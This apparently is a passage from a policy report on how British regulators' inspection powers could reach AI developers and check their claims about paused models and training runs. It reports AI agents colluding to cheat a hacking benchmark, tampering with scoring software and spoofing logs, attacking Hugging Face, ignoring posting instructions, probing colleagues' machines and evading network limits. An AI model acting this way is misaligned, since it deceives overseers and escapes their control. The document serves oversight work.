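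Section 100(3) of the Online Safety Act lets an Ofcom official view systems, features and algorithms remotely as they operate, or watch the results of a test as they appear. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* gives the example of checking what a platform recommends to children. The company might set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old, use it to watch a few videos about dieting, and let Ofcom see what the platform recommends next. The official does not need to copy the algorithm, so there is less risk that someone will steal it.

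Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) sets out who must comply with each power. In the table, an "ancillary service", such as a payment system, supports a regulated service, and an "access facility", such as an app store, is something people use to reach a regulated service.

| Power | What Ofcom can obtain | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice, section 100 | Documents, answers or test results | The regulated company, or anyone else who appears to have the information or to be able to produce it |
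| Remote viewing, section 100(3) | A live view of software or of a test | The regulated company, or a provider of an ancillary service or access facility |
| Skilled person's report, section 104 | An outside expert's findings | The regulated company |
| Interview, section 106 | Answers from an individual | Certain people connected with the regulated company |
| Entry without a warrant, Schedule 12 | An inspection of business premises and documents | The regulated company and people on its premises |
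| Audit, Schedule 12 | A check of compliance, including the service in operation | The regulated company |
| Entry with a warrant, Schedule 12 | A search, and material that officials can take away | The regulated company and people on its premises |

Ofcom must normally give at least seven days' notice before it enters without a warrant. An audit is broader than an inspection and similar to the ICO's assessment notice, because officials can ask staff to explain the systems and can watch the systems run. To carry out a search, Ofcom must apply to a magistrate for a warrant and show grounds for suspecting a breach. Under the guidance, Ofcom will typically choose the least burdensome power that doesn't compromise its aims, so a search would be unusual.

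If Ofcom intends to base a decision on information that a company provided voluntarily, it generally expects to use its legal powers to confirm that the information is accurate and complete. A company that gave a careless answer in a meeting would then have to repeat or correct it under threat of a penalty.

So far, Ofcom has mainly used its powers under the Act to send information notices. It has sent many, and in October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two of them. It does not appear to have announced any compulsory test, remote viewing, entry or audit under the Act, though it may have used some of these powers without publicity. There is therefore little public evidence about how well remote viewing works, or how easily a company could mislead the official watching.

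Section 100(3) covers only what a system is doing "in real time", so a company could show Ofcom a working safety filter that had been off for most of the previous month. To discover that, Ofcom would have to demand the old logs and the record of changes to the software. As with AISI's tests, the version in the demonstration may not be the one in use, so it would help to compare the results with those from an ordinary account that the company did not know about.

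Ofcom can use these powers only for online safety. It could ask how a social network uses an AI model to recommend posts or generate pictures, but it could not inspect a model that a developer uses only for its own research and has never connected to a regulated service.

### The search of X's offices in Paris

On 3 February 2026 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office searched the French offices of X, Elon Musk's social network, which offers an AI system. Officers from the national gendarmerie and Europol, the European police agency, took part.

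The prosecutors had opened their investigation in January 2025 after complaints that X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. They later extended it to Grok, the AI model that Musk's company xAI develops and X offers to its users. Grok had produced posts that denied the Holocaust, and people had used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The suspected offences included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, denial of crimes against humanity and interference with a data-processing system. X denied wrongdoing and called the search politically motivated.

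X had already refused a request similar to an Ofcom inspection. In July 2025 it said that the French authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about users' posts, and that it would not provide them. It also objected that the experts it expected to do the analysis were biased against it. The search took place about six months later.

The prosecutors do not appear to have published a list of what they took, and French criminal investigations are generally confidential. It is therefore unclear whether they obtained Grok's internal records or only emails and office computers. Most of the engineers who built Grok work in the United States, so the Paris office may have held little about how the model was trained.

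A criminal search of this kind has a different purpose from a regulator's inspection. The French officers were looking for evidence of particular offences to use at trial, and suspects had the right to remain silent. A regulator can ask a company to explain its system, watch a test, require changes and return later to see whether they worked, even if nobody has committed a crime. Prosecutors have less reason to keep testing a system once they have the evidence for their case.

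In response to the images that Grok produced, Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, and the ICO began investigating X and xAI on the day of the Paris search. Neither regulator appears to have announced a search of the companies' premises.

### Speed, volume and expertise

Entering a building quickly protects data less well than paper records, because an employee in another country can delete a log from a cloud server while officers are in the company's London office. A duty to preserve records, like the one in competition investigations, may therefore protect more evidence than a fast warrant. It would work best if the regulator also notified the cloud provider, which could prevent deletion.

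Appeals can also take longer than court hearings about a search. The political party UKIP appealed against an ICO information notice in November 2017. A tribunal dismissed the appeal in July 2018 and described the party's original answers as brief, inadequate and possibly inaccurate. UKIP appealed again, and in November 2018 the ICO still could not pursue that part of its investigation. The insurance company Eldon and the campaign group Leave.EU also challenged their audits, which the ICO had not completed by October 2020.

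The ICO estimated that its 700 terabytes were equivalent to about 52 billion pages. Forty investigators each reading one page a second without stopping would have needed 41 years to read them all. The investigators had to rely on software to find relevant material, and much of the delay came from working out how the items related to each other. A regulator checking whether a training run ended on a particular day could avoid most of this work by asking for the scheduler's entries for that week. It would need to take a larger copy only if those entries looked incomplete or altered.

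At the investigation's busiest, more than 40 ICO staff worked on it full-time, and the ICO also hired outside lawyers and forensic specialists. It later set up a permanent team for high-priority investigations. Once the investigators had found Cambridge Analytica's modelling, it was fairly easy to understand because it used standard tools that any data scientist would have recognised. A frontier AI developer writes much of its own software for training and monitoring models, and changes it often. An inspector would need help from people who have worked on such systems, many of whom have worked, or will later work, for the companies they would be inspecting.

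## Records, staff and computers outside Britain

An inspector who enters the London office of OpenAI or Anthropic will find researchers and laptops, but the access logs, the model weights and most of the chips are likely to be in the United States, along with the managers who decide what the London staff can see. An engineer in London can open a log on an American server, but an administrator in California can end that engineer's access within seconds.

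Whether the inspector gets the log depends on how far the British statute applies outside Britain, what the engineer has permission to access, and whether American law allows the company to show the log to a foreign official.

### The KBR ruling

British courts presume that Parliament does not intend an Act to apply abroad unless it indicates otherwise. The presumption comes from international law and from comity, the respect that states show for each other's authority. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) faced this presumption in the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021).

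KBR, Inc is an American engineering company that had British subsidiaries but had never carried on business in Britain itself. In April 2017 the SFO, which was investigating one of the subsidiaries, sent it a notice under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the SFO demand documents and makes refusal a crime. The subsidiary handed over some documents but said that its American parent held any others. When officers of the parent came to London for a meeting in July, the SFO handed one of them a second notice demanding material the parent held abroad.

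A lower court upheld the second notice because the parent had a "sufficient connection" with Britain. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Section 2(3) does not expressly mention foreign companies, and the justices thought that adding a test of sufficient connection would amount to rewriting it. The SFO argued that serious fraud often crosses borders, so the power could not achieve its purpose if it applied only in Britain. But Parliament had provided for foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one country asks another to obtain evidence for it. That system includes safeguards on how investigators use documents and when they return them. The court thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant to let the SFO bypass these safeguards by threatening foreign companies with prosecution.

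The SFO can still use section 2(3) to make a British company produce documents that it keeps overseas.

### The BMW and Volkswagen ruling

The CMA had more success in its investigation of car recycling. In April 2022 it issued notices under section 26 of the Competition Act that covered the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen, their German parents, and every other company in each group. BMW's subsidiary replied that it could not access or call for its parent's files, and Volkswagen's subsidiary replied that the information was not accessible from its premises. BMW's parent refused to respond further, and the CMA imposed the maximum fixed and daily penalties then allowed.

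The Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court heard the two carmakers' challenges together and ruled against the CMA, calling its interpretation "aggressively extraterritorial". The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024).

The judges started from the purpose of the Competition Act, which bans cartels that companies form abroad but carry out in Britain, and lets the CMA investigate them. If the CMA could not demand documents from the foreign members, companies would have an incentive to organise cartels overseas and keep the evidence there. Parliament had created a separate system for obtaining foreign evidence in fraud cases, but not in competition cases. The judges gave less weight to the fact that a company that ignored a section 26 notice faced a civil penalty, not a criminal conviction.

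The wording of section 26 also supported the CMA's position. The section applies to "any person", which the Act defines to include an "undertaking", a term from European competition law for a business that operates as a single economic unit, even if it consists of many companies. When the CMA sends a notice to a British subsidiary, it can therefore treat the subsidiary as having access to the whole group's documents. The subsidiary cannot excuse itself by saying it has no legal power to make its parent hand them over.

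The CMA's barrister accepted in the Court of Appeal that a dawn raid on foreign premises was "out of the question" and that a penalty against a foreign company could be difficult to enforce. The judgment came 21 months after the notices.

The judges discussed a tax case, *R (Jimenez)* (2019), which, unlike these two cases, concerned routine checks. The Court of Appeal had upheld a notice requiring a British taxpayer living abroad to provide information so that officials could check his tax position. The power applied only to people who might owe British tax, and ignoring the notice was not a crime. An AI law with similar limits would have a better chance of reaching foreign records than one modelled on the SFO's power.

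### How Parliament settled the point for the CMA

The carmakers appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Ashurst's *DMCC Act*, but Parliament dealt with the uncertainty through the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which added section 44B to the Competition Act. Section 44B states that the CMA can send a section 26 notice to someone outside the United Kingdom and demand documents held abroad. The recipient must either be under investigation or have a "UK connection", which covers British nationals, people who habitually live in the UK, companies incorporated there and anyone who carries on business there.

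The 2024 Act also lets the CMA send notices by email or give them to any director or manager of the company. Parliament used similar wording about foreign recipients and information for consumer law enforcers, so the drafters of an AI law could copy it.

The law should mention foreign records explicitly. Otherwise an American developer could rely on the KBR ruling, especially if refusing to answer was a crime. The "UK connection" test would also help decide which other companies had to produce records. An American cloud provider with British customers would have to produce its records of a developer's activity, but a data-centre operator that did no business in Britain would not.

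### What an inspector could open from London

If Parliament gave an AI inspector the CMA's powers, including the power to operate computers on the premises and demand information accessible from them, the result would depend on how the developer was organised.

A British parent company with servers abroad would be the easiest to inspect. Ineffable Intelligence would be an example if it rented foreign computers. The inspector could lawfully open whatever the staff's accounts could reach, including scheduler records on the foreign cluster. The company could close those accounts or block connections from the office, but its managers in Britain would be responsible, and a court could order them to restore access. The regulator could also demand copies of the company's records wherever it kept them. The foreign cloud provider could also cut the connection, for instance on its government's orders.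 Some governments object to foreign officials remotely searching computers on their territory.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have American parents, although DeepMind began in Britain. The inspector could open anything that the London staff could open. The law firm Travers Smith points out that even the carmakers accepted that their British subsidiaries had to produce overseas documents that the subsidiaries controlled. Records that only the parent can open are harder to get, but the inspector could demand them if the law treated the whole group as one business, as competition law does. Otherwise the London office could give the same answer as BMW's subsidiary, and that answer might well be true.

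The American parent could use technical controls to block much of an inspection. It could give London researchers access only to their own jobs on the cluster, or require an administrator in California to approve each search of the logs. If the administrator withdrew everyone's access just after an inspector arrived, British authorities would find it hard to punish someone in California, and the London staff could truthfully say that they could not restore it. The inspector would therefore be wise to copy the important logs before asking for explanations.

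Researchers who help to train large models need to see how their training runs are going. The parent company therefore could not lock its London researchers out of its systems for long without losing their work. An inspector would probably learn much more from an office with such researchers than from one that only handles sales.

If a US company has no British staff, there is no London terminal for an inspector to use. The inspector could try the company's public products, but that would reveal almost nothing about internal deployment. The regulator could email a notice, and a company that sells subscriptions to people in Britain probably carries on business there, but the company could ignore the notice. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. After Ofcom began acting against 4chan, an American site, the site's lawyers said it would not pay a penalty, and it sued Ofcom in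 a US court. Mutual legal assistance might help if there was evidence of a crime, but not with a routine check.

### Orders and requests from the US government

Even a cooperative developer may be unable to show a British inspector what it has. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this meant disabling both models for all its customers. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said that their letter gave no specific details.

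In a note republished by Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under an order like this, Anthropic could not let a British inspector use the models, and its British engineers in London would lose access too. The order concerned access to the models, so the company might still have been free to disclose a log of who had used them. A broader order could also cover technical records, because detailed training logs could help a competitor build a similar model.

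Other American rules could prevent disclosure. Records of a developer's work for the US military or intelligence agencies may be classified. American law generally stops companies that provide communication services from giving the content of customers' messages directly to a foreign government. An agreement with Britain makes an exception for investigations of serious crime, but a routine check would not qualify. European companies can raise similar objections, and BMW's parent told the CMA that answering voluntarily might breach German and EU data-protection law. A company can usually avoid a British penalty if it has a reasonable excuse, and a clear legal ban in its own country might well be one.

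In September 2026 the US government interrupted British testing without issuing an order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Politico first reported the request on 24 September, citing that official and another person familiar with the matter (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg.

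According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a Politico report, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 but said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The article says OpenAI and Anthropic could either withhold models from one of the world's best-funded testing bodies or risk annoying the White House.

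British officials played down the interruption, which came while the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York to argue that AISI should play a leading part in international AI safety. The government said that AISI was still working closely with the United States and the developers, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone" (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). That is a reasonable case for cooperation, but it also amounts to admitting that Britain depends on others. AISI could test the newest American models only while the US government did not object.

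In October the US government dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. A minister said Britain had been given access to test the latest models, according to The Indian Express. The companies can now share their models but are not obliged to, and the US government could repeat the request.

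A British inspection law would have made the September request harder to follow. The companies broke no law by doing what the White House asked, but if British law had required them to provide access, they could have told American officials that refusing access would be illegal. That argument would be much weaker against a binding order such as the one in June, because a company would have to break one country's law or the other's.

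### Market access and British staff as leverage

American developers have reasons to cooperate even when a British regulator cannot easily force them. They sell to British businesses, and their London offices employ researchers who would be hard to replace. Ashurst notes that the CMA can now base its penalties on a company's global turnover, so a fine could exceed the British subsidiary's entire earnings. An AI regulator with the same power could pursue the group's assets in Britain without help from an American court.

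The staff could be even more useful, because an inspector with the power to compel answers could ask an engineer which clusters the company used last month, even after the parent had closed the engineer's account. American secrecy rules might cover some of the answers, but the inspector might still learn enough to send the parent a precise demand for documents.

British regulators have changed the plans of large American companies before. In 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and the companies restructured the deal to win its approval. But they needed that approval to complete the purchase, whereas a developer does not need British permission to train a model in Texas.

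A company can also give up part of the British market. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud data from British users after the Home Office reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted files. American officials then pressed Britain to drop the demand. An AI developer that faced an unwelcome inspection could keep its best models out of Britain and ask its own government to complain.

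Losing those models would hurt British businesses as well as the developer. Burnham has said he wants to find the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and keeping it safe, and his government would probably not ban a popular product over one unanswered question about a training run. A regulator would have a better chance with a modest demand, because a developer is much more likely to hand over a week of scheduler records than a model's weights to protect its British business.

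## Checking a claim about internal deployment

In July 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents, and had later restored limited access with closer monitoring. A modest demand for records could test this claim.

### OpenAI's account of the pause

OpenAI designed the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions and published the results on GitHub, a public website.

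OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole as well as individual actions. If the monitor detects a possible rule violation, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To check the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, that the ones they missed were all of low severity, and that it had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access "several weeks ago".

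OpenAI volunteered some embarrassing details, which makes its account more believable than a bare assurance. But it did not name the model, give dates for the pause, or say how many people had access before and after it. It also did not say whether anyone could use the model during the pause.

### The records behind each part of the claim

An inspector could divide the claim into five parts. The table pairs each part with existing powers that Parliament could copy.

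| Part of the claim | Records to compare | Powers that could obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Which model OpenAI paused | The company's list of model versions, and change records showing when each was in use | An information notice, like Ofcom's |
| Who had access | Permission lists with their past versions, and usage logs | A visit at which staff must show records on screen, like an ICO audit |
| When the pause began and ended | Usage logs, change records and incident tickets | An information notice, with a duty to preserve records like the one in competition cases |
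| What the monitoring covered | The monitor's settings and alerts, and what users did about them | A compulsory test, like the CMA's in digital markets |
| Whether there were exceptions | Written approvals and staff messages | A compelled interview, like HSE's, or a search under warrant if there is suspicion |

Identifying the model is difficult because a developer may keep many checkpoints from one training run, under internal names that staff can change. It could stop using one checkpoint, switch to a slightly later one, and still truthfully say that it had paused the first. OpenAI trained its model further before restoring access, so the version it restored was probably not the one it had withdrawn. It also refers to restoring access to "models with long-horizon capabilities", in the plural. An inspector should therefore ask for every version from the same run, and use digital fingerprints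 of the weights to check whether a model with a new name is actually an old one.

A permission list normally shows who is currently allowed to use a model. An inspector who arrived in December would need the history of changes to see who was on it in June. One entry may also cover a group of several hundred staff, or an automated account used by thousands of AI agents. Usage logs record the requests made, but someone has to explain which person or program used each account.

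When a pause begins, the usage log should show almost no activity. It would look the same if someone had switched off the logging, so the inspector should compare it with a record from a different system, such as the scheduler's list of chips that were running the model. OpenAI's published account is consistent with pausing the model within an hour of the worst incident or after weeks of smaller ones. Incident tickets, in which staff report a fault and record their response, would show how quickly the company acted, unless automatic deletion had removed them.

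To find unmonitored sessions, the inspector would need a full list from the system that runs the model, and could use software to match it against the monitor's list. Checking a sample by hand is less reliable. If 1 per cent of sessions ran without monitoring, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

If only 5 sessions in every 10,000 ran without monitoring, the same sample would have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even so few unmonitored sessions could be a serious gap, because this model may spend days on a single session.

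OpenAI's monitor also lets the user decide whether a paused session continues. An inspector should count how often users let it continue, and read some of those sessions to see whether they were right. The company says the safeguards were deliberately conservative at first, and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. Change records would show when it made each adjustment. A regulator could then require OpenAI to run the same difficult situations under the old and new settings. OpenAI would have to repeat each one many times because, as it acknowledges about its own replays, a model does not always misbehave in the same way.

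Exceptions are the hardest part to check. Somebody must have run the model during the pause, because OpenAI was retraining it and testing the safeguards. An inspector would need to find out whether staff also used it for ordinary work, but a log might label both as testing. Approvals and messages could help to tell them apart, unless a manager gave permission in conversation.

OpenAI published the statement on 20 July, a week after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not mention the attack in it. The assurance about circumvention covers only the model that had come back into use. An inspector with the list of versions and the usage logs could check whether any version of that model had taken part in the attack.

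### What METR learned from the records of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders have seen some of OpenAI's records of the attack. Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. METR published their findings on 26 August 2026. In the text beSpacific reproduced as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed no information important to METR's conclusions.

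The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had put about 1,200 of them in separate test environments, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then cooperated for several days on ways to make the scoring software accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report, counts more than 70,000 messages on the board and 700 agents that joined the attack. They apparently attacked to find out how the scoring software worked.

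The agents also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts (records of an agent's work) that the investigators examined were spoofed. An inspector would rely heavily on such records to check a claim about monitoring. Regulators usually worry that a company's managers will alter its records, but with AI agents a record may be false even if every manager is honest. Logs are therefore much better evidence if the company stores them where its models cannot change them.

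METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a developer's records in a few days. But OpenAI defined the period in question as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to it. They also had far more material than they could read closely. Even if all three worked on all six days, each would have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day to cover the whole board. They wanted to understand how the agents had behaved in an incident that OpenAI had already admitted. Checking the July statement would have required other records, such as those showing which staff used the long-running model during the pause.

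Before the investigation, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. If the law required such a log, an inspector could compare it with a company's public statements and ask why an incident that staff remembered was missing.

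### Questions for staff when the logs are silent

Logs record what a computer did but seldom show why people made a decision. The word "limited" in OpenAI's statement could mean that twenty people had access, or two thousand. A log might show the number, but only someone involved could say whether the company chose the word to be accurate or to reassure people.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both former OpenAI researchers, gave MPs some reason to ask about this in their evidence to the Commons committee on 13 October (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

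Neither man was describing the July pause, and Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, accepted that its culture may have changed since then. Their evidence is more useful as a guide to what an inspector should ask current staff. The inspector could ask the person who drafted the July statement whether someone took a date or a number out of earlier versions, and ask the staff who rated the monitor's failures as low-severity whether anyone had disagreed. Some engineers might have given a higher rating to the failure in which the model explored its user's machines and tried without success to get into those of other OpenAI employees.

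MPs put the former employees' evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind immediately afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). An inspector would learn more from the engineers who control access to a model than from the policy staff who answered the MPs.

Staff can mislead an inspector without lying. A researcher who lost access in June may believe that the whole company did, when another team still had it. The inspector should interview people separately and ask each what they saw or did themselves. A user of the model, the engineer who ran the servers and a reviewer of the monitor's alerts would each know different things about the same week. If their accounts differed, the inspector would know which records to check first.

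Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to republish a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were scared to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a cautious employee might now avoid any interview that was not compulsory.

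### How much confidence each kind of access supports

METR's summer visit gave it much deeper access than it had for an ordinary model test. In one such test, in June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely. It could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its safety practices. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. For most facts about how OpenAI used the model internally, METR had only the company's answers.

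Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from internal deployment long before release, and many depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The argument is persuasive, even though Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself and so had an interest in the conclusion.

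Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation at the top level. Its team has company laptops, its own office space and the internal tools that staff use every day. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to talk to the team as openly as they would to colleagues.

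The table estimates how well different kinds of access would support a claim like OpenAI's.

| Kind of access | Example | What outsiders could establish | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statement | OpenAI's account of its pause | What the company is willing to say in public | Low |
| Remote testing and written answers | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | How the model behaves, with little independent evidence about who uses it | Low |
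| A few days with internal records | METR's investigation at OpenAI | What happened in one incident on agreed dates | High for that incident, low for other internal use |
| Months of employee-like access | METR at Anthropic | Probably all five parts, if evaluators can read the logs and talk freely to staff | Fairly high, unless managers set out to hide something |
| Employee-like access backed by legal powers | None for AI in Britain | The same, along with records and answers that the company would prefer to withhold | High for records and staff within the law's reach |

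Even with the deepest access, an evaluator could not attend every conversation, so some doubt about exceptions would remain. A large exception, such as a whole department that carried on using the model, would be much harder to hide because many people and systems would leave traces of it.

### Surprise visits and permanent evaluators

A surprise visit works best for checking a claim about the present. The inspector can see which models an engineer's account has access to, and whether the monitor is running, before anyone has time to change the settings.

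OpenAI's pause would have been very difficult to catch this way, because the company announced it only after restoring access. An inspector relying on public statements would have arrived several weeks too late and had to reconstruct the pause from logs. An evaluator who worked there permanently could have seen it as it happened. If they had an employee's access, they would have lost the model themselves, and colleagues who still had it might have said so.

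Permanent evaluators can also follow changes that seem unimportant on any one day, such as staff gradually making a monitor less sensitive. But they depend on the company for their access, and perhaps for their income. A visiting inspector knows less about the systems but does not need the company's permission to enter.

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. More than 100 researchers and other specialists responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they received. They also say evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

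Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not seem to meet the condition about other business. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture may still do the job well, but it has more to lose from a critical report than an organisation with no other business with Anthropic.

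METR is a better test of the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Elbadil reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can ask it to remove certain information, such as sensitive customer data. METR can tell readers about these removals without revealing the information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but unlike them, METR has no legal right of access and depends on Anthropic's invitation.

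OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, so it should finish around March 2027. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring too. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised.

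Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to checking a claim about internal deployment. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators should try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, one of which is that the models have not attempted subversion (secretly working against the developer's intentions) during internal use. OpenAI will provide training records, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess.

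Under the terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that one team had kept using the long-running model during the pause, and that the logs for that week no longer existed. Apollo could not report this unless OpenAI confirmed it. It could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also makes the interviews less useful when there are no records to rely on instead.

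At the end of November the prime minister asked developers to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts among the four protections Burnham wants other countries to agree to.

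## Checking a claim about a training run

Between July and October 2026 OpenAI twice halted part of its training because its AI agents had got past its security controls. Most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI's own statements, which leave much for an inspector to establish.

### What OpenAI paused and when it resumed

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Containers are isolated environments in which agents can run code. On 18 August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gave an update on 1 September in *Path to Astra*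 (2026).

Another pause came after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work on its most capable models.

| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for longer | The affected run, then other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
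| What fell outside the pause | Smaller-scale training and evaluations, and some work on Astra that met new security rules | Work on less capable models |
| When work resumed | 28 August for the large run; no date for the rest | 1 October |
| When OpenAI announced this | 1 September | 23 October |

OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week pause. Its description covers only reinforcement learning, so pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, could have continued throughout. In August the company called the large run "planned", but in September it said it had "restarted" the run. The scheduler's records would show whether the run had begun before the pause.

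The September wording is ambiguous too. OpenAI said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, training without tools could continue. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) applies the phrase only to inference, meaning the use of models, which would make the pause much wider.

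The length of this pause depends on when the count starts. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single run. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days. OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

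An automatic safety switch failed on 20 September, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. An inspector could easily check the delay by comparing the time of the alert with the time the scheduler recorded the end of the run, and could ask what priority the alert had.

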